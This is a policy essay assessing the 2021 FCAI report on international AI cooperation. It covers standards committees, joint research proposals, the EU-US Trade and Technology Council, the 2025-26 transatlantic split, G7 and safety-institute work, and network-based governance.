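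"Strengthening international cooperation on AI" offers evidence, which it describes as anecdotal, that China had not dominated ISO, the IEC or IEEE. Proposals for China-centric standards without technical merit had made no progress, and some Chinese participants had reportedly made useful contributions. The evidence does not cover the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which governments have more say. Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed redesigning the internet's basic protocols there in 2019, but the plan failed after Western opposition.

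Later events partly support the report's view. The American organisation ANSI still runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024. However, China also wrote its own mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect in September 2025. Separate standards seem to appear mainly where a government has its own law to support, which is also why Europe needed EN 18286. None of this shows whether Chinese delegates have delayed work inside the committees.

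The weakest part of R12 is the penalties. Kerry and colleagues mention "trade and other measures" but don't explain who would decide whether a delegate was obstructing a standard or only objecting to it, as members are entitled to do. A government that restricted trade over a committee dispute would also make standards bodies more political, which the report warns against.

### Should industry lead?

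Limiting governments' role in setting standards leaves companies with more influence, and some standards involve questions of rights. A standard can specify how to compare a hiring tool's results for men and women. But if the tool shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women, someone still has to decide whether that gap is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to do so.

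Civil society groups rarely have staff to spare for years of meetings. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Outsiders also struggle to follow the work. A post on the AI Standards Hub said that until drafts became public, getting a clear picture "required insider access to committee meetings". The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a case about the process, brought by someone who had questioned the committee's transparency and range of experts. In November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

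Kerry and colleagues argue that technical expertise, transparency and due process prevent the capture of standards bodies, but they were thinking mainly of capture by a state. Giving each country one vote does little to restrain an industry, since a multinational can have employees in several national delegations. Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which partly addresses this concern, though a diverse committee can still have a corporate majority.

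The Commission's review is a better safeguard, because a public authority can reject a standard that protects people poorly. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. ISO/IEC 42001 undergoes no comparable public review when a buyer requires it by contract. The objection therefore has considerable force against standards that set acceptable levels of harm, but little against those for terminology or test methods.

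### Joint research

In R15, Kerry and colleagues recommend common criteria and governance for large international research projects. They hoped that governments would settle policy differences while working on something concrete. Their models are CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station, which were organised differently. CERN's member states fund a permanent laboratory under a treaty. In the genome project, existing laboratories in several countries divided up the work and published the data. National agencies each supplied parts of the space station. Kerry and colleagues concede that all three projects flourished in the 1990s, when international politics was friendlier.

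One candidate they mention is AI for earth observation and climate. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, had proposed a research centre on this subject along the lines of CERN, and the report says it received €50 million from the Commission. The project meets most of the report's six criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | AI for earth observation and climate |
|---|---|---|
| Global significance | A problem that needs several countries | Strong, since weather and climate cross borders |
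| Global scale | More resources than one government would easily provide | Strong for satellites and sensors, weaker for AI models |
| Public good | Work that companies would not do alone, with results open to all | Strong for data and storm warnings, weaker for forecasting models |
| Collaborative test bed | Real regulatory and ethical questions to settle | Weak, since weather data raises few privacy or discrimination issues |
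| Assessable impact | Progress that can be measured | Strong, since forecasts can be compared with what happened |
| Multistakeholder effort | Governments start it and others help run it | Strong, since weather agencies and universities already cooperate |

Companies' work has since weakened the argument based on scale. In 2023 Google DeepMind and Huawei each published an AI forecasting model that beat the leading conventional system on many measures. Both trained their models on free historical data from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, so the governments' most valuable contribution was the data. R15's weakness as a test bed is a bigger problem. Governments can cooperate on storms because they disagree about so little there, so the project would do little to settle their disputes over AI policy. Medical research would be a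 much better test, but much harder to start.

The forum returned to the question at a roundtable in February 2022, where it considered climate, public health, economic measurement and privacy-enhancing technologies. The resulting Brookings paper, *AI cooperation on the ground*, recommended climate monitoring and privacy-enhancing technologies. Work on the latter would at least have made the governments deal with their differences over data.

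The EU and the US pursued both ideas in an arrangement on AI for the public good, signed on 27 January 2023. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) lists five areas: extreme weather and climate, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture. An official told reporters that American and European data would stay where they were and that researchers would build models that could learn from both (Insurance Journal, 2023). The two sides also planned to share results with countries that lacked the means to do such work, according to the European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023), which mentions no budget. The arrangement closely resembles R15, but there is no evidence that the forum inspired it.

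Progress was slow. By April 2024 the working groups had defined milestones in weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction, according to the White House. The weather group had also chosen two use cases (ECMWF), one of which was forecasting tropical cyclones in the Caribbean with the American weather agency NOAA. ECMWF's *Use case 1* lists possible work, such as feeding measurements from NOAA's reconnaissance aircraft into European simulations, comparing the two sides' models and training local forecasters. ECMWF's notes from a meeting on 14 August 2024 record an agreement to work together, share data and compare model outputs, and a plan to meet again in September (ECMWF, 2024).

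There is no sign that this produced a joint forecasting system. The German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* has since urged policymakers to consider "reviving" the arrangement's public interest work, which suggests that work had lapsed. Meanwhile, the EU built its own system, Destination Earth, a set of detailed simulations of the planet that ECMWF helps run and that has now entered a further phase (Science|Business).

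No permanent international institute has appeared either. The US National Security Commission on AI proposed a US-based one in 2021, and researchers at Stanford University made a fuller case for it in 2022. The nearest result is RAISE, a virtual institute for AI in science that the European Commission launched in November 2025, with €107 million for a pilot. It pools computing power, data and researchers. RAISE is also compared to CERN, but it is meant to strengthen European science rather than bring the seven governments' policies together.

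## How did EU-US cooperation on AI fare, and was the report's strategy sound?

The FCAI report's strategy depended most on the EU and the US, which were the largest markets among the seven governments and had the most different plans for AI. Their main forum, the Trade and Technology Council, did useful technical work for about three years but bound neither side, and its ministers have not met since April 2024.

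### The Trade and Technology Council

The TTC first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021, four weeks before Brookings launched the report. Ministers declared support for trustworthy AI, criticised social scoring by authoritarian governments and commissioned a study of AI's effects on work. They also said that the council would not limit either side's freedom to regulate. This made the TTC easy to accept but also meant that neither side had to change a draft law because of it.

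In December 2022 the EU and US published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management. It called for agreeing on terms, cooperating on standards and measurement tools, and tracking AI risks. Like the report's recommendation R11, it put terminology first.

Experts from both sides published a first list of 65 terms in May 2023 and updated it in April 2024. The list helps officials and engineers understand one another, but regulators still have to use the definitions in their own laws. In the roadmap, the EU and US also promised a shared tracker of AI risks, which does not seem to have appeared. At the last ministerial meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, they set up a dialogue between the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and the US AI Safety Institute.

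The TTC had more effect on export controls than on AI. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the TTC helped the EU and US coordinate restrictions within weeks. Both already had the legal powers they needed and agreed on the aim. On AI, the US had few such powers, and the EU was still negotiating its law. The TTC's format was therefore probably not the main obstacle to cooperation on AI.

### The break of 2025 and the talks of 2026

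On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and criticised the EU's digital laws by name. The US and the UK then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which the EU, Canada, Japan and China signed. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan that aimed for American dominance and promoted exports of complete American AI systems. The plan also said that international bodies had produced burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. At a forum conference that October, Paul Timmers, a professor at KU Leuven, warned that American talk of dominance could strain transatlantic cooperation unless it came with genuine partnership, according to Brookings' *The American AI Stack and the World*.

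The disagreement also became a trade dispute. President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules hurt American companies. His main European targets were the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online. The AI Act was a lesser target, though in April 2025 the US mission to the EU objected to the Commission's draft code of practice for general-purpose models.

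A trade deal reached at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025 capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 per cent. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 440 votes to 151. Stan (2026) points out in *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* that this left open whether the two digital laws would survive American pressure.

The two sides still talk, but mostly about trade and supply chains. In June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. By November it was resisting an American plan to widen the initiative into an economic security pact. Although the TTC had updated its list of shared terms two years earlier, the two sides still disagreed over terminology. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate,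 according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

Ten governments signed the resulting San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The list of signatories in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) includes five members of the forum (Australia, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US) but not the EU or Canada. On 30 November EU trade ministers spoke by video with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, about transatlantic trade. The summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) mentions economic security and trade diversification, but not AI.

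Meanwhile, the US has made arrangements that do not involve the EU. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump, and the US announced a dialogue on AI with China. The American government has not given up on AI safety or diplomacy, but it no longer treats agreement with Europe as the natural starting point, the way the FCAI report did.

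### General-purpose models, the report's main omission

The report has little on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Kerry and colleagues list GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and two image classifiers among trained models that developers can reuse. Otherwise they treat AI mainly as separate applications, each with a use that a regulator can classify.

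A general-purpose model does not fit a scheme that regulates AI by its use. Suppose a small company licenses a language model and turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants, a high-risk use under the AI Act. The company did not choose the training data and may not be able to see it. The model's developer could test it much better but sells it for no particular purpose, so a law based only on uses would place few duties on the developer. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks, exist before any customer has chosen a use.

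This omission was common in 2021. The Commission's draft AI Act had no rules for such models either, and EU member states only began discussing such rules the month after the report came out. Kerry and colleagues also excluded national security, although it later became a major reason for governments to cooperate on advanced AI. But they deserve credit for raising collective risks under R4.

The forum caught up with general-purpose AI fairly quickly. It discussed the subject on 7 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Brookings' list of its meetings. Participants also reviewed progress on the report's recommendations that day, but the list includes no findings. Later meetings covered generative AI, the G7's work and the new AI safety institutes.

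Much of the cooperation on these models went through the G7, which began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. According to Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, the TTC had agreed to develop a code of conduct, and the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, which became the basis for the code the G7 adopted later that year. The code asks developers to test models for serious risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, publish their models' limitations and protect them from theft. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 supported the process. The OECD built a system for companies to report how they follow the code, but they describe their own practices and face no penalty under the code for ignoring it.

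Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* treats the G7 code as a way to bring American and European policy closer, since the two used different thresholds. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, while the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have faced the EU's strictest duties but no American reporting requirement based on its training compute. The two sets of rules were never in force at the same time, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the EU's duties began that August.

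The Hiroshima process continues with less political support. Officials updated the reporting system in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process, according to Brookings' briefing for the forum's July 2026 dialogue. The leaders gave more attention to child safety, supply chains and infrastructure.

The safety institutes have changed too. Britain set up the first one around the time of its Bletchley summit in November 2023, and the US soon followed. In 2025 the British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their international network also dropped "safety" from its name that December and now emphasises measurement and evaluation.

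CAISI still has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. The June 2026 order on advanced models created a separate voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order put the Treasury and security agencies in charge and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. Brookings says it is unclear whether the scheme will connect to CAISI's tests. If it doesn't, CAISI, the body best placed to share methods with Europe, may see less of the most important American testing.

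### Were the two sides too far apart?

One objection to the report's strategy is that European and American interests and legal systems differ too much for serious alignment. Alex Engler, who co-wrote the report, became less optimistic. In February 2022 he argued in Brookings' *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation* that new rules and appointments under President Biden were bringing the US closer to the EU. His *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, published by Brookings in 2023, describes an American approach spread across many federal agencies, often without new legal powers. Without such powers, an agency can enforce existing law against a discriminatory lender, but it usually can't make a developer document a model's training data.

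The 2021 report partly anticipated this, since it did not expect complete alignment. But it did not address how easily the US could reverse course. Congress never passed a general AI law, so American cooperation depended on executive orders, guidance and appointments, all of which a new president could replace. The data transfer framework has the same weakness. Governments can align more easily before laws are fixed, partly because they have not yet committed to anything, but this also makes it easier for them to change their minds.

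The objection is therefore strong against common risk tiers and redlines, which require governments to want similar things from regulation. It is weaker against technical work such as NIST's comparisons of its framework with those of Japan and Singapore, which remain useful whether or not a government wants strict rules.

### Could the EU have spread its rules alone?

Another objection is that the EU didn't need an agreement. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread abroad through the EU's market. A company has to follow EU rules to sell there. If making a separate version for Europe costs more than following those rules everywhere, the company applies them worldwide. It may then ask its own government to adopt similar rules so that domestic competitors face the same costs.

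How well this works for AI depends on what a rule covers. Training a leading model is so expensive that few developers would train a second one for Europe, so rules on training data or testing before release could affect the model everywhere. Rules on use are much easier to confine to one market. An employer can turn off emotion-recognition software for its workers in Paris and leave it on in Chicago. Companies can also keep products out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with new AI models that could process images, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

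Other governments can also copy the law. Kerry and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the GDPR became a template for other countries' privacy laws and that Brazil's AI bill resembles the AI Act, while India was looking for a lighter approach. But none of the other six forum governments has adopted the EU's risk tiers. The EU itself has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, so companies have less reason to change their products worldwide to meet them.

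The EU still needs cooperation despite its market power. American companies' complaints about having to follow EU rules helped cause the trade dispute, and foreign organisations have little say in rules that spread through market power. Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026) report in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* that some participants in the forum's April 2026 dialogue said European AI standards might become the global benchmark through a process that organisations outside the EU find hard to influence. Following the report's advice to consult other governments before legislating would have helped with this, but the EU has less reason to do so the more it expects its rules to spread anyway.

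### Who is left out?

The seven governments represented almost half of world output in 2021, by the report's count, but a small minority of countries. Critics can fairly ask why these seven should shape rules for everyone else. Kerry and colleagues replied in 2025 that small, like-minded groups can agree faster and that others can then join. The OECD's AI principles spread this way, becoming the basis for a declaration by the G20, which includes China. However, countries that endorse a finished text have less influence over its content than those that wrote it.

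They may also have different priorities. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The government of a country with few data centres may reasonably care more about access to AI than about aligning rules for the firms that sell it.

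China has promoted its own organisation, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, criticised the American alternative as "an exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), though China's organisation has no Western members either.

| Forum | Members or supporters | Are the EU and US both in it? | Is China in it? | Position in late 2026 |
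|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and Technology Council | EU and US | Yes | No | No ministerial meeting since April 2024 |
| Hiroshima process | G7 and 49 other governments by early 2025 | Yes | No | Voluntary reporting continues |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members | Yes | No | Renamed, with a focus on measurement |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories by June 2026 | Yes, but the EU did not sign the November declaration | No | Expanding its work |
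| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories | No | Yes | Founding agreement signed |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Yes, the EU through its member states | Yes | One more meeting planned, in May 2027 |

Including everyone also has drawbacks. Forum participants called the UN discussion abstract, and its current mandate covers only one more session. A smaller group is better suited to detailed work such as comparing test methods, but it needs the right members. The UN's scientific panel estimates that the US has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves at most a tenth for the other six forum governments. Without the US, those six could not supervise most advanced AI, though they could still cooperate usefully. The EU and Canada, for example, finished negotiating a digital trade agreement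 in October 2026 (European Commission, *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement*, 2026).

The forum's seven members are the wrong group to address some risks. Kerry and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the US and China agree first. The new dialogue between those two countries is more relevant to military AI than anything the seven could settle.

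### From common rules to a network

By 2025 Kerry, Meltzer and Renda had changed their emphasis. With Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, they published *Network architecture for global AI policy* on 10 February, the day before Vance's speech. They opposed a central regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the UN secretary-general and OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested. They argued that AI changes too quickly and affects too many interests for one body to govern, and that overlapping forums could instead try different methods, so that if one failed, others would continue.

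The report's model is the internet, which works without a central governing body. The comparison is only partly convincing. Computer owners have a strong reason to follow the internet's protocols, because a computer that ignores them can't communicate with the others, but a developer can ignore a voluntary code on AI and still sell its product. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises much broader questions of public policy than internet protocols do, but they don't explain what would replace that incentive.

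"Strengthening international cooperation on AI" claims that a network of forums is resilient. The Hiroshima process and the safety institutes outlasted the TTC, which supports the claim. But a network is much less resilient when its forums depend on the same government. The US was a leading member of all three, so one election weakened them together.

In 2026 the forum discussed a draft report, "Decoding AI Governance", which argues that rules can be compatible without being identical. It calls texts that others build on "anchors" and the links between the texts "hooks". For example, a company's report under the Hiroshima process could also help it meet the AI Act's transparency duties. A map of such overlaps would save small firms work and wouldn't require any government to change its law. This approach is more modest than the 2021 report's goal of aligned regulation, but also more realistic.

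Tanner and colleagues report that one participant drew a useful distinction between two goals that are often confused under the word "interoperability". Technical systems need to exchange information, while laws only need to be compatible enough for a company to obey both. Participants also thought countries differed mostly in language and infrastructure rather than goals. That is hard to accept after 2025, because the EU and the US can translate each other's terms but disagree about whether governments should impose any binding duties on AI developers.

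Participants in the July 2026 dialogue were less optimistic. Several questioned what Pax Silica offered without a public plan. After Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted assurances that they would keep access to advanced American models. Kerry and colleagues had worried in 2021 that different rules would stop companies from selling AI across borders, but by 2026 some of America's partners were worried that the US government would block American sales to them.
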